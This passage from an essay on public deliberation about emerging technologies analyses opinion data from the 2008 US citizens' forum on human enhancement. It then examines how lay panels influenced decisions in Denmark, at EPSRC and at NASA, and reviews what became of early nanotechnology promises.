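Cobb also asked people how confident they were in each answer and used this to build a stricter score. A correct guess earned nothing, a confident correct answer earned one point and a very confident one earned two. A confident wrong answer lost a point. Someone who guessed all six answers correctly and admitted it would get full marks on the simple score and zero on the strict one. The average strict score, on a scale from −6 to 12, rose from 3.72 to 8.96. By this measure panellists had learned a good deal, since many of their early correct answers had been guesses or close to it.

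However, neither score explained people's final opinions or how those opinions had changed. Cobb suggests that the questions may have had no logical bearing on the opinions. This seems likely, because knowing what a transhumanist is gives people little reason to want or refuse a brain implant. A better test would ask about facts that ought to matter to the decision, such as whether surgeons can remove the implant or what evidence a company needs before selling it. Without such questions, the forum can show that people learned and that some opinions changed, but not that learning caused the changes.

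### Opinions of five imagined devices

Panellists also gave their opinions of five hypothetical uses of the technologies. The remaining people in each case neither supported nor opposed the use.

| Imagined use | Opposed, before and after | Supported, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Implants that send information from one person's brain to another's | 30% → 51% | 31% → 11% |
| Devices that feed information into the brain during sleep | 27% → 40% | 37% → 26% |
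| Drugs given to prisoners to prevent escapes | 41% → 51% | 34% → 26% |
| Bionic eyes that magnify and zoom | 14% → 36% | 32% → 29% |
| Implants that detect disease before it becomes dangerous | 1% → 3% | 89% → 89% |

Opposition to the first four rose, although the change for the prison drugs was small enough to be due to chance. For the brain-to-brain implants, the net change was from support to opposition, since the share of panellists on neither side hardly moved, from 39% to 38%. For bionic eyes, support fell by only three points, and the new opposition came mainly from a drop in the share on neither side, from 54% to 35%.

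The briefing may have contributed to this. It included fictional scenes of the future, which scientists had checked for technical plausibility. In one, a chip feeds information into its owner's brain at night. The owner gradually loses the ability to sleep without a magnetic cage attached to the head and upper neck, and has to attend nine months of classes to learn to think with the chip. Support for feeding information into the brain during sleep then fell from 37% to 26%. A scene about a chip with no such drawbacks might have had a different effect. An organiser could test this by giving each version to half the panellists.

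The steady 89% for disease detection is easier to interpret. The same people, after the same briefing and sessions, didn't become more hostile to everything. Cobb notes that this fits national polls, in which Americans supported enhancements only when they were closely tied to health.

### When half the panel has no opinion

The questionnaire also asked whether the benefits of using nanotechnology for human enhancement would exceed the risks. The share of panellists with no opinion fell from 55% before the forum to 3% afterwards, so the share giving each of the other answers could rise. The right-hand columns below exclude panellists with no opinion. For example, 23% of all panellists is about 51% of the 45% who had an opinion beforehand.

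| Answer | All panellists, before | All panellists, after | With an opinion, before | With an opinion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits exceed risks | 23% | 46% | 51% | 47% |
| Risks equal benefits | 16% | 23% | 36% | 24% |
| Risks exceed benefits | 6% | 28% | 13% | 29% |
| No opinion | 55% | 3% | | |

The share of panellists who expected more benefit than risk doubled, while the share who expected more risk than benefit more than quadrupled, so supporters and opponents of the technology could each truthfully cite a figure in their favour. Among all panellists, the lead of benefits over risks barely changed, from 17 points to 18. Among those with an opinion, it fell from 38 points to under 20.

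Which calculation is better depends on what the organiser wants to know. The figures for all panellists show how a vote on the last day would have differed from one on the first. The figures for people with an opinion come closer to describing the balance of views, but about 38 people had an opinion at the start and about 66 at the end, so much of the later group had no opinion at the start. With so few people, a change from 51% to 47% is too small to be meaningful. Cobb found that the overall change on this question was not statistically significant.

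Neither calculation shows whether people who began with an opinion changed it. That requires a table comparing each person's first and second answers. If ten people move from expecting benefits to expecting risks and ten others move the opposite way, the totals stay the same although 20 people have changed their minds. Cobb deliberately reports net change, because equal and opposite moves would not alter the result of a democratic decision. That makes sense for predicting a vote, but finding out whether discussion changes minds also requires data on the individual moves. Cobb says many more people changed their opinions than the totals indicate.

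### A headline from another question

North Carolina State University, where Hamlett and Cobb worked, announced the results under the title *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*. The announcement mainly reported that the share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 82% beforehand to 66% afterwards. But in the answers above, 23% of panellists said beforehand that benefits would exceed risks, and that share rose afterwards.

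The figures of 82% and 66% come from a separate question about how certain people were that the benefits would be greater. Hamlett and colleagues don't say how many people the percentages cover, and the question isn't among those whose wording Cobb later published. The question may have had no option for people without an opinion, or the researchers may have left those people out.

The researchers did leave unsure panellists out of another result. They report that support for making medical insurers pay for enhancements fell from 74% to 55%, but in Cobb's figures for all panellists it fell only from 40% to 38%. The 74% comes from excluding the 46% who were unsure at first, since 40 out of the remaining 54 is 74%. Among all panellists, the share who thought individuals should pay for themselves rose from 14% to 32%. If the researchers treated the certainty question in the same way, some of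 its 16-point fall could also come from people forming an opinion for the first time.

The headline had some basis. On a scale from 1 to 11, panellists' average support for government spending on enhancement research fell from 7.3 to 6.3, the largest fall for any area they rated. The share who thought society should avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development rose from 39% to 53%. But hope increased along with worry, and the university's announcement mentioned only the worry. Powell and colleagues report that in the five panels outside Madison, the Wisconsin site, the share who were very worried rose from 1% to 15%, while the share who were very hopeful rose from 28% to 46%.

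### Testing for pressure from the majority

The questionnaires could also be used to test whether social pressure distorts deliberation, as critics feared. If people in the minority give in merely because they are outnumbered, a group that leans one way at the start will lean further that way at the end, and its members' answers will become more alike. Researchers call this process a polarisation cascade.

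Cobb tested the critics' prediction that panels would move further in the direction they already leaned. Each panel answered three questions, on worry, hope and the balance of risks and benefits, using a scale from 1 to 3 with 2 as the midpoint. A panel that averaged 1.7 on worry before the forum leaned towards being unworried, so a later average of 1.4 would fit the prediction. This gave 18 cases, but one could not be tested because the panel started exactly at the midpoint. The average moved further from the midpoint in six of the other 17, four of which concerned hope, but never by a statistically significant amount. According to Cobb's published figures, the spread of answers narrowed in only four of the 18 cases.

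This is reassuring, but the panels were so small that only a large effect would have been detectable. Most comparisons involve 6 to 14 people. The largest change against the prediction, when the California panel's average for worry went from 1.3 to 2.3, is based on only three people who had expressed a feeling both times. Cobb also points out that few panellists began with strong views about human enhancement, and that a more contentious subject, such as stem cells, might produce more pressure to conform.

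The test also can't detect an influence that pushes every panel in the same direction. Opinions of the five imagined devices moved the same way at all six sites, with one exception. This agreement is less impressive than it would be if the sites had been independent, because their panels had read the same briefing, questioned the same experts and talked to one another online for 18 hours.

Panellists reported little pressure. About 90% agreed that their group's report reflected their preferences, and 81% endorsed almost every major point in it. People who have just signed a document may be reluctant to disown it, so a secret vote on each recommendation would have been stronger evidence.

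NanoJury UK came closer to this. It brought 16 members of the public together in Halifax, Yorkshire, in June and July 2005. According to *Nanoethics, Science Communication, and a Fourth Model for Public Engagement*, the University of Newcastle and Greenpeace organised it, and the jurors heard expert witnesses and made 23 recommendations. *The NanoJury in the United Kingdom* explains that the format didn't aim for consensus, so voting was a natural way to finish. The votes let readers see which recommendations had divided the jury, but a final vote can't show whether anyone changed their mind unless the organiser also takes one at the beginning.

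### What else might have changed people's minds

The American forum had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions at the same times without taking part, so nobody can say how far opinions would have moved anyway. Panellists knew for weeks that they would be discussing the subject, and presumably talked to friends about it. Answering a long questionnaire can itself start people thinking. Cobb acknowledges most of this and calls the design "quasi-experimental".

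Dropouts are another problem. Nearly all the people without a second set of answers were white, and they were disproportionately wealthy and highly educated. Losing them made the panels more like the general public. But many of the published percentages compare 85 people before deliberation with 68 or 72 after. If the people who left had been especially keen on the technology, their departure alone would have made the panels look more sceptical. Cobb avoids this in some of the tests by comparing only the people who answered both times.

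The organisers could have used the rejected applicants as a reasonable control group. Powell and colleagues mention that everyone who applied had filled in a questionnaire, including some 260 people who didn't get a place. Sending them the final questionnaire in April would have cost very little. The rejected applicants would have differed somewhat from the panellists, who were chosen partly to balance age, race and income, but drawing lots within each category would have removed most of the difference. The organisers could also have posted the briefing to half of the rejected applicants, to find out how much people change from reading alone.

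Such comparisons matter because a month-long forum is expensive, and Cobb doubts it is clearly better than simpler methods. In spring 2008, three American science museums tried an evening event of two expert talks followed by small-group discussion. In *Summative Evaluation of NISE Network's Public Forum*, Flagg and Knight-Williams (2008) compared 32 people's answers before and after the event. Their ratings of both nanotechnology's risks and its benefits for American society rose, much as worry and hope did in the larger forum.

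The museum audience was unusual, since half worked in science or medicine, and the evaluators decided that a control group wasn't practical. The results therefore can't show that the extra weeks add nothing, but they do suggest that a few hours are enough to raise awareness of both risks and benefits. Any advantage of deliberating for a month is more likely to be in the quality of people's reasons, which neither questionnaire measured well.

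Powell and colleagues interviewed members of the Madison panel before and after the forum. In her questionnaire answers, one student moved from expecting more risk than benefit to expecting more benefit than risk, and became less worried. In the interviews she called herself fairly uncertain both times, but by the end she could explain that her answer depended on whether public or private researchers came to dominate the field, because she expected private ones to put profit first. What the questionnaire recorded as a change of side was a clearer understanding of what her answer depended on. Everyone on the panel had changed in some way, including people who gave identical questionnaire answers both times.

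### Four workshops in two countries

All of these figures concern one country and mostly one use of nanotechnology. For *Deliberating the risks of nanotechnologies for energy and health applications* (2009), Pidgeon, Harthorn and colleagues held four concurrent half-day workshops in Santa Barbara, California, and Cardiff, Wales, on nanotechnology for energy and for health.

The researchers had expected the two countries to differ because Britain had been through the BSE crisis and the argument over genetically modified crops, but they found only small differences. *People in the U.S. and the U.K. Show Strong Similarities* (Gallessich, 2008), the university's own account, reports that British participants knew more about past failures of regulation, which led some to raise particular worries. In both countries, participants concentrated on benefits but doubted that they could fully trust governments,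 industry and scientists to control the technology.

The subject of the workshop mattered much more. Participants saw little wrong with energy applications but thought health and human enhancement raised moral dilemmas. Barbara Harthorn, who led the research, explained that people who felt an urgent need for new energy sources saw high benefits and lower risks, whatever materials or processes were involved.

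Four workshops are too few to rule out that some groups had more cheerful members. But the finding agrees with Cobb's results, in which support for disease detection was eight times as high as support for brain-to-brain implants by the end. It also implies that if a briefing changes the use people have in mind when a survey asks about "nanotechnology", their answers can change without their values changing.

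### The same text, opposite conclusions

Opinion polls had found that people who claimed to know more about nanotechnology tended to be more favourable to it. Many commentators concluded that the public would come to like it as knowledge spread. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and several colleagues tested this idea, known as the familiarity hypothesis, in an experiment with 1,850 people. They randomly assigned participants to receive either balanced information about risks and benefits or no information, then compared the two groups' opinions. This random assignment provided the control that the citizens' forum lacked.

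Reading the information divided people by cultural outlook, which the researchers had measured separately, and did not make them more favourable overall. Those who valued individual freedom and accepted social hierarchy mostly concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility mostly concluded the opposite. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* adds that the commentators had confused cause and effect, since people who already liked technology were more likely both to have read about nanotechnology and to approve of it. An earlier working paper by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2007), had concluded that even a small amount of information could divide people in this way.

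This complicates the hope that a fair briefing will bring people together. *Public perceptions and expectations*, for example, reports deliberative workshops on organoids (small, simplified versions of organs grown from cells) held in Denmark, Greece and Italy in 2021. It concludes that responsible communication is likely to reduce unwarranted concerns and build trust, but Kahan's experiment suggests that the effect may depend heavily on who is reading.

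Cobb and Kahan use "polarisation" for different things. Cobb asked whether the members of a panel moved together towards the side most of them already favoured, while Kahan asked whether people with different values moved apart. The two can't easily happen together within one mixed panel, so Cobb's finding of little polarisation doesn't contradict Kahan's result.

Averages can hide such a split completely. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of egalitarians and individualists, and half of each group expects more benefit than risk. After reading the briefing, 30% of the egalitarians and 70% of the individualists expect more benefit than risk. The panel average is 50% both times, although the two groups are now 40 points apart.

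Something like this could have happened in the 2008 forum. Answers about risks and benefits became more spread out on five of the six panels. Cobb reasonably treats this as evidence that majorities weren't pressuring people to conform, but it is also what one would expect from Kahan's result if people with different values were reading the same briefing. Cobb did not report results by cultural outlook, and political leaning would be a poor substitute because the 89 people selected included only about eight Republicans and a dozen conservatives.

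Discussion could equally prevent the split. Kahan's participants read on their own, whereas the panellists spent a month hearing from experts and from people who disagreed with them, with a facilitator to keep things civil. To find out, researchers would need to measure people's outlook first, then randomly assign them to get nothing, to read the briefing, or to read it and discuss it on mixed panels. If reading widened the gap between outlooks and discussion narrowed it, Kahan and Cobb would both be right, and there would be a strong case for paying for the discussion. If the gap was just as wide after discussion, the 2008 panellists were probably too alike in outlook for anyone to notice it.

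### Experiments with a comparison group

No nanotechnology exercise seems to have tried this, but researchers have run controlled studies of deliberation on other subjects. In a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, Cynthia Farrar, James Fishkin and colleagues had half the participants discuss expansion of the local airport first and the sharing of tax revenue between towns second. The other half used the opposite order. Midway through, each half had discussed only one subject and could serve as the control group for the other. In their 2010 article, they reported that discussion only slightly changed opinions about the airport, which people had already argued about for years, but had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few had considered. Nanotechnology in 2008 was more like revenue sharing, so one would expect large changes on the panels, and these might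 have been much smaller ten years later.

Fishkin and others ran a bigger study in 2019, called America in One Room. More than 500 registered voters from across the United States discussed five national issues, including immigration and health care, over a long weekend, while a control group only answered survey questions. Participating Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. This is the best reason to think that organised discussion can counteract the split that Kahan found. It isn't conclusive for new technologies, because nobody on a nanotechnology panel had a party position to move away from, whereas voters discussing immigration already knew where their parties stood and could learn that the other side was less extreme than they had assumed.

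Comparison with a control group also measures only the combined effect of the whole weekend, including the briefing, the experts and the company of strangers. Scheufele (2011), in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End*, argues that moderated events reveal little about how people argue in ordinary life, and cites research in which unmoderated discussion of controversial science drove groups further apart. Moderation doesn't guarantee equal participation either. In an early deliberative poll, the five most talkative members of each group made more than half of the comments, and the five quietest made less than 8%.

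Scheufele would rather put the effort into lasting public debate through the media and everyday conversation. That would reach far more people, but they would get information without a facilitator or a mixed group to discuss it with, much as in Kahan's experiment. Scheufele's criticism is strongest when organisers present a panel's opinions as a forecast of what the public will think.

### Effects after the last questionnaire

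Most of these studies stopped measuring when the event ended, but the museums sent another questionnaire two weeks later. Of the 17 people who replied, about three-quarters said they were paying more attention to news about nanotechnology and had discussed its benefits with others. The people who replied were probably the most enthusiastic, so the share among all participants is likely to be lower.

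Some effects of deliberation take longer and reach people who never attended. After a 2005 consensus conference on nanotechnology in Madison, volunteers formed the Citizens' Coalition on Nanotechnology. In the summer of 2007 a local journalist interviewed coalition members for a newspaper story about the technology's risks. Powell and colleagues report that this journalist then joined the Madison panel in the 2008 forum, and that another panellist mentioned the story when explaining why he had applied. The 2005 conference had therefore helped to recruit for the 2008 forum and to inform at least two of its panellists before they answered the first questionnaire.

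## Carrying the result into decisions

The six American panels of 2008 learned a good deal about human enhancement and wrote six reports, but no one in government was required to read them. Organisers have to arrange the link between a debate and a decision themselves, preferably before they recruit anyone. They should also know which effect they want the debate to have, because each effect takes different evidence to demonstrate. For all of them, the hard part is showing what would have happened without the debate.

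| Possible effect | Evidence that the debate caused it | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A changed rule | Drafts from before and after, with a change that matches the panel's advice and nobody else's | Ministers or scientists already wanted the change |
| A changed research budget | The funder's ranking of the options before and after it saw the result | Expert advisers had the same favourites |
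| A changed agenda | Minutes, speeches or new posts that cite the debate, on a subject that officials had neglected | News events or a campaign on the same subject |
| Trained participants | Comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and later records of who stayed active | Active people are more likely to volunteer |
| No effect | A record that the decision-maker read the result and kept to the original plan | The panel agreed with the plan, or the effect came later |

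If a panel recommends what the sponsor already intended, nobody can tell whether the panel mattered. There is much better evidence of influence when the sponsor follows advice it did not expect. Cambridge's rules, for instance, included conditions that the citizen panel had proposed and the federal guidelines lacked. After GM Nation?, by contrast, British ministers made decisions that the field trials already pointed to.

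### An American law on public discussion

U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Public Law 108-153), which became law in December 2003, required the national research programme to hold "regular and ongoing public discussions" through a federal coordination office. The act listed citizens' panels, consensus conferences and educational events as possible methods, to be used "as appropriate".

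According to the blog Technopolis (2004), the House of Representatives' version of the bill provided for occasional citizens' panels to evaluate the research. Critics claimed that such exercises had not worked, and the Senate reportedly cut the clause. The final text restored part of it.

The council of federal agencies that oversees the programme had to consider any recommendations from these discussions. It also had to tell Congress each year how far the programme had adopted the advice of an official advisory panel, drawn mainly from universities and industry. Congress would learn how much the agencies spent on ethical and social questions, including public discussion, but the act did not require a report on what became of the public's recommendations.

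The act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over fiscal years 2005 to 2008, but reserved none for public discussion. Guston (2008), in *Arizona Institute for Nanoelectronics*, lists the main grants for research on nanotechnology and society. Arizona State University received $6.2 million and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million. Another $3.1 million went to projects at Harvard and UCLA and at the University of South Carolina. Arizona State spent its grant on opinion surveys, laboratory studies and teaching as well as public events, and the 2008 forum was one project among many.

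Federal money paid for lay panels, but as part of a university's research. According to a book chapter, *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, recruits were told they would make recommendations for policymakers, although the forum had no formal link to any policymaker's decision. This is unsurprising, since the act's phrase "as appropriate" let officials decide whether to hold a panel at all, and no agency had to name a decision that a panel could inform. Research grants also follow their own timetable rather than policymakers'.

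The organisers tried to make up for this afterwards. On 9 March 2009, about a year after the panels met, Guston arranged a briefing for the nanotechnology caucus in Congress, at which researchers handed out summaries of the recommendations. Some of the Colorado panellists wrote an open letter urging their representatives to listen. By the end of the forum, panellists were more confident in their own ability to deliberate but less likely to agree that policymakers listen to people like them. They seem to have judged the situation correctly. (Anyone who wants to look up the law should know that the chapter misprints its number as 108-93.)

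An organiser may still be able to cite the clause when asking an agency to sponsor a panel. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* points out that many of the act's provisions have no expiry date, although the act authorised spending only through fiscal 2008. But the organiser would have to find a decision for the panel to inform.

### The Danish parliament and its panels

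The Danish parliament had no duty to follow its panels' advice, but its own Board of Technology convened the panels, usually on subjects related to upcoming legislation. Sclove credits the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing parliament's decisions to limit the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, ban the irradiation of all food except dry spices, and leave genetically modified animals out of the first national biotechnology research programme.

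The most striking effect Sclove lists is the exclusion of the animals, which probably followed the 1987 conference. If the panel caused it, about 15 laypeople influenced which research a government funded while the field was still young. However, Sclove doesn't trace how the effects came about. Danes were already arguing about biotechnology before the conference, and parliament might have excluded the animals anyway.

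A historian could test the panel's influence by comparing the first draft of the research programme with the panel's report and the final text. The exemption for dry spices would be an even better test because it is so specific. If it first appeared in a panel's report, that panel was very probably its source.

Some of the influence was on companies rather than parliament, so a count of new laws would miss it. In the early 1990s the biotechnology company Novo Nordisk re-evaluated its research strategy after a panel deplored the design of animals to suit industrial farming but endorsed genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. Sclove also quotes a European industrialist who thought that a more critical environment had helped product developers foresee some negative reactions and improve their products early.

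The main study of the panels' influence is *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998), which reports a postal survey of members of parliament, long interviews with some of them and a poll of the public. Sclove adds that the members generally appreciated the conferences, and that several eagerly took the reports down from their office shelves during the interviews. By 1995 about 35% of Danes knew of the conferences. Politicians' statements are rather weak evidence of influence, since few would tell an interviewer that they ignored the public. But members who kept a report within reach could well have used it for a question to a minister or a line in a speech.

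Consensus conferences did not necessarily have the same influence in other countries that copied the Danish procedure. In *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, Dryzek and Tucker compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. They found that the potential of such panels differed greatly between political systems, and described the Danish system as one that actively includes outside voices.

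### Choosing research on nanomedicine

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the country's lead funder of nanotechnology, had £15 million to spend on nanotechnology for medicine in 2008. It could concentrate on only one or two areas, so it commissioned public workshops to help choose them. The physicist Richard Jones, who advised EPSRC and sat on the steering committee, describes in *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008) how the organisers used advice from researchers, companies and doctors to offer the public six possible areas.

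Participants strongly supported the research overall. They ranked prevention and early diagnosis first, and better-targeted drugs for serious diseases second. They had the most misgivings about "theranostics", small devices inside the body that would measure a patient's chemistry and adjust the treatment automatically. Many scientists were enthusiastic about them, but participants thought they gave too much control to a gadget. Participants were lukewarm about drug discovery because it seemed likely to benefit drug companies.

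In June EPSRC invited proposals on early diagnosis and targeted drug delivery, the public's two favourites. Two months later, *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public* (Corbyn, 2008) reported that EPSRC had declined to fund some research largely because the public objected. Liam Blackwell, EPSRC's senior manager for nanotechnology, replied in a letter that the council had not closed any field. He said that scientists could still apply to its other schemes for money to study theranostics, and that the public's view was only one of several it had considered. The letter describes the effect more accurately, since the public influenced the priorities of one funding call.

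Even this is difficult to prove. Early diagnosis and targeted drugs are obvious medical goals, so the experts might have chosen them without any workshops. Theranostics is better evidence, because participants and many scientists disagreed about it and EPSRC left it out. Jones told Corbyn that the workshops had given the council "something to think about which was not obvious". EPSRC could have provided much stronger evidence by ranking the six areas before and after it saw the results and publishing both rankings.

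Blackwell promised to tell applicants and reviewers about the public's hopes and concerns for the two chosen areas. Jack Stilgoe, a researcher at Demos, thought the real test would be how different the funded projects looked. Participants wanted technologies that gave people more control over their own health. A home test and a hospital scanner could both count as early diagnosis, for example, but the home test might give people more control.

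Jones thought the narrow range of options produced a more focused discussion than earlier exercises, whose recommendations some people had found generic. But participants could choose only among six uses of nanotechnology, so they could not move the money to nursing or public health. Jones also said the process had been expensive and slow, and did not expect EPSRC to repeat it for every funding decision.

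### NASA asks about asteroids

NASA gave citizens a more technical choice. It was planning a robotic mission to bring asteroid material into orbit around the moon, where astronauts could visit it. The spacecraft would either capture a whole asteroid about 10 metres across (option A) or pick a boulder off an asteroid ten times as large (option B).

In 2013 NASA asked outsiders for ideas, including ways to involve the public. ECAST, a network of universities, museums and think tanks that Sclove had proposed three years earlier, offered to run a pilot project for less than $200,000. Farooque and Kessler (2023), ECAST's coordinator and the responsible NASA manager, recall in *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* that ECAST planned to hold the forums in December 2014. NASA's leaders wanted the results sooner because they were about to choose between the two options, so the organisers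 moved the forums to November.

The forums took place in Phoenix and Boston. *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues, 2021) gives a total of 186 participants. Farooque and Kessler report that participants preferred option B by three to one, but Kaplan and colleagues call the preference nearly unanimous.

NASA's specialists wanted to know the reasons for the vote as well as the result, so the organisers went back to the notes from each table. Participants liked option B mainly because it could help develop ways to protect the Earth from asteroids. This helped NASA's managers answer critics who suspected that participants hadn't understood the choice.

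NASA's leaders did not include the forums in their formal criteria, but they asked for a summary of the first results. In early 2015 they chose option B (ASU News, *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, 2015). Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, said the public's support may have "pushed it over the threshold", though he did not think it had decided the matter. He had also expected the public to choose B, which seemed the logical option. The forums therefore probably reassured managers about a choice they were already inclined to make. A strong public preference for A would have been a much better test of the forums' influence.

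The forums may have had more effect on NASA's agenda. Participants wanted NASA to lead the defence against asteroids, and were disappointed that it wasn't already doing more. In 2018 a NASA official said their views had influenced the agency's creation of a planetary defence office. That is one person's recollection, and a meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 had also drawn attention to the danger. If the official was right, the forums mainly affected a subject that mattered less to NASA than the choice between A and B. The wider asteroid programme ended in 2017.

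In *NASA Pays For Decision Making Advice On A Decision It Already Made*, on the website NASA Watch, Cowing (2015) complained that the report was published months after the choice. Cowing later added that NASA had reportedly received some results in time. A short public note in December 2014, saying what NASA had received and when, would have prevented the confusion.

Cowing also objected that participants seemed to have seen only NASA's information, although Congress and many planetary scientists doubted the value of the mission. This objection is harder to answer, because Kessler admits that the NASA team wanted to discuss how to capture an asteroid, not why. When ECAST's social scientists drafted some broad background questions, NASA's programme leads took them as a provocation, and the project nearly collapsed. Kaplan and colleagues concede that the debate was too narrow because of NASA's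 priorities.

### How often anyone uses the advice

The NASA forums informed a decision more successfully than any other ECAST project. By 2021 the network had held 40 citizen deliberations in 18 American cities, with about 2,100 participants. Some local planning authorities used the results of its forums on climate resilience, but many did not. In Buffalo, New York, the regional transport council used a forum's results in its planning for automated vehicles. ECAST had also scheduled five meetings on nuclear waste for the Department of Energy, but the project ended when the administration changed.

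In 2017, Harvard scientists planning a field experiment for research on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth asked ECAST to hold a debate on the experiment. ECAST did not want to help win public acceptance for a disputed project, so it found independent funding and held forums on such research in general, at which participants could reject it altogether. Kaplan and colleagues say that this made the debate more legitimate but left it with no specific decision to influence and no traceable effect. By contrast, when ECAST worked with NASA, the agency used the results but restricted the questions.

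The organisers conclude that their results were most useful when a project was directly connected to a decision and had a strong supporter inside the organisation making it. This is their own judgement, and they did not measure influence in the same way across projects. Farooque was later gloomier, saying that other federal agencies had supported larger exercises without using them to inform their programmes or administrative decisions. NASA has not held another such forum. Kessler thinks the first was possible because the project had a budget, support from the top and somebody willing to take the risk.

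Some effects do not involve a decision. In *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, Guston (1998) studied the 1997 lay panel on telecommunications and democracy and found the clearest effects among the participants, not in telecommunications policy. Training citizens is worthwhile, but a sponsor who wants only that should tell the participants.

The percentage of a panel's recommendations that the sponsor adopted can misrepresent the panel's influence. Suppose a ministry adopts eight of a panel's ten recommendations, all of which it had already planned, and rejects the two that would require a concession. The adoption rate is 80%, although the panel changed nothing. Another panel might have only one of its ten recommendations adopted, but that one might stop a large programme. A useful count would have to separate the recommendations that changed a plan from those that merely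 matched it.

### Terms to agree with the sponsor

An organiser can settle most of this before recruiting anyone. The sponsor should agree to the following terms in writing.

| Term | What to ask for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A named receiver | The person or committee that will make the decision, with a deputy in case of staff changes | Everyone welcomes the report and nobody has to act on it, as in 2008 |
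| A date before the decision | Results at least a few weeks before the decision, even if the full report comes later | The advice arrives late, or appears to, as with NASA |
| A written reply | A published answer to each recommendation by a fixed date | The sponsor thanks the panel and does as it likes |
| A record of rejections | The reason for each refusal, and what evidence might change the answer | Nobody can tell a considered refusal from neglect |

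The sponsor should also write down its plans before the debate begins and keep them sealed until it replies, so that anyone can compare the plans with the reply. In the nanomedicine case, EPSRC might have replied that it had been considering theranostics, had left it out of this call partly because of the public's concerns, and would still accept proposals on it elsewhere. Blackwell's letter contained much of this, but only because EPSRC disliked how a journalist had reported the story.

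Written replies to public debates are not unusual. EPSRC and the bioscience funder BBSRC published a joint response to one of the Nanodialogues, a series of British experiments in early public debate. Participedia lists both the response and an evaluation of the project. French ministries have had to account publicly for the results of national policy debates since the law of July 2010.

A sponsor can still give bland reasons, but legislators, journalists and former panel members can challenge those more easily than silence, especially if the sponsor has to report again a year later on what it did about the recommendations it accepted. If the sponsor refuses all these terms, the organiser should tell volunteers before they sign up, unlike in 2008, when the panellists had to work it out for themselves.

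### Who elected the panel?

A stronger arrangement would oblige the sponsor to do what the panel recommends. The usual objection is that nobody elected the panel. Voters can remove a government that makes a bad decision, but a lay panel disbands after a few weekends and its members aren't accountable for the consequences. A panel of 15 may also differ from the public in ways that its quotas missed. These problems are especially serious for a decision that affects the whole country and is hard to reverse, such as banning a field of research.

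Keeping the panel advisory, as Cambridge did, fully meets the objection. Joss concluded that participation should help elected representatives decide, not replace them. The drawback is that representatives can still ignore the advice, which is why the written reply matters.

Supporters of binding panels could also point out that unelected people already make many decisions about research. Managers and expert committees chose the priorities for nanomedicine, for example. This is a fair point, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because ministers and parliamentary committees can question a funding agency's managers, change its budget or replace its leaders, and they can't do any of this to a panel that has dispersed.

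An elected body could instead delegate a limited decision in advance. A funder, with its minister's approval, might let a panel distribute £1 million of a £15 million programme among projects that scientific reviewers had already judged sound. The panel's authority would come from elected politicians, who could withdraw it next time. This seems reasonable for small choices that are easy to correct.

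A council could also agree that a panel's recommendations will take effect on a set date unless it votes them down. Elected members would keep the final say, but to stop a recommendation they would have to reject it in public rather than ignore it. This would suit a council that receives one such report every few years, but one that received a dozen a year might let a bad recommendation through because nobody had found time to read it.

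## How far public input can reach on revolutionary technologies

Even when a sponsor gives a panel real power, someone still has to explain to its members what they are deciding about. This is hardest when people expect a technology to change society but nobody can yet say how. Nanotechnology is a useful test because enough time has passed to compare the early promises and fears with what happened.

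### What became of the nanotechnology promises

In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the American national nanotechnology research programme, with an initial $500 million. According to the newsletter essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, he promised devices that would translate speech as fast as people talk, and "molecular computers the size of a teardrop". Two years later a government agency forecast a market of more than $1 trillion by 2015.

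The most ambitious promise came earlier, in Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler described assemblers, tiny machines that would bond atoms into any stable pattern their designers wanted. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* explains that they were supposed to "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Drexler also warned that self-copying machines might spread and consume the living world, a fear that became known as "grey goo".

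Many scientists thought this too absurd to discuss, but the physicist Richard Jones, who later advised on the British nanomedicine workshops, explained why. His 2004 Physics World article, *The future of nanotechnology*, considers the robot submarine often shown in magazines inside a blood vessel. At that size, water is so viscous that momentum hardly matters. Molecules constantly hit the submarine, so its parts bend and flex at random, and surfaces attract each other so strongly that it would probably stick to the first one it touched. Jones did not think Drexler's machines broke any physical law, but he thought they were the least likely route to useful results. He thought engineers would do better to copy living cells, which exploit both the random motion and the stickiness.

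By then Drexler had concluded that molecular manufacturing didn't need self-copying machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that fear of them had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from serious issues.

| Expected or feared around 2000 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assemblers that build almost anything, atom by atom | Nobody has built one; manufacturers mostly rely on chemistry and on ways of etching chips |
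| Grey goo | No self-copying machine exists that could escape |
| Molecular supercomputers and instant translation | Phones translate speech, using silicon chips with nanoscale parts |
| Brain implants that enhance healthy people | Implants help some patients, many of them in trials |
| A trillion-dollar nanotechnology industry | Chip, drug and materials companies use the methods, mostly without the name |
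| Harm from loose nanoparticles | Still uncertain for many products, partly because companies don't disclose what is in them |

The most important product, lipid nanoparticles, hardly featured in the popular picture. These tiny fatty capsules carry the RNA in the main Covid-19 vaccines, which billions of people have received. Jones had mentioned similar capsules in 2004 as an example of something useful "if crude". An organiser choosing a subject for a national debate that year would probably have chosen the robots instead.

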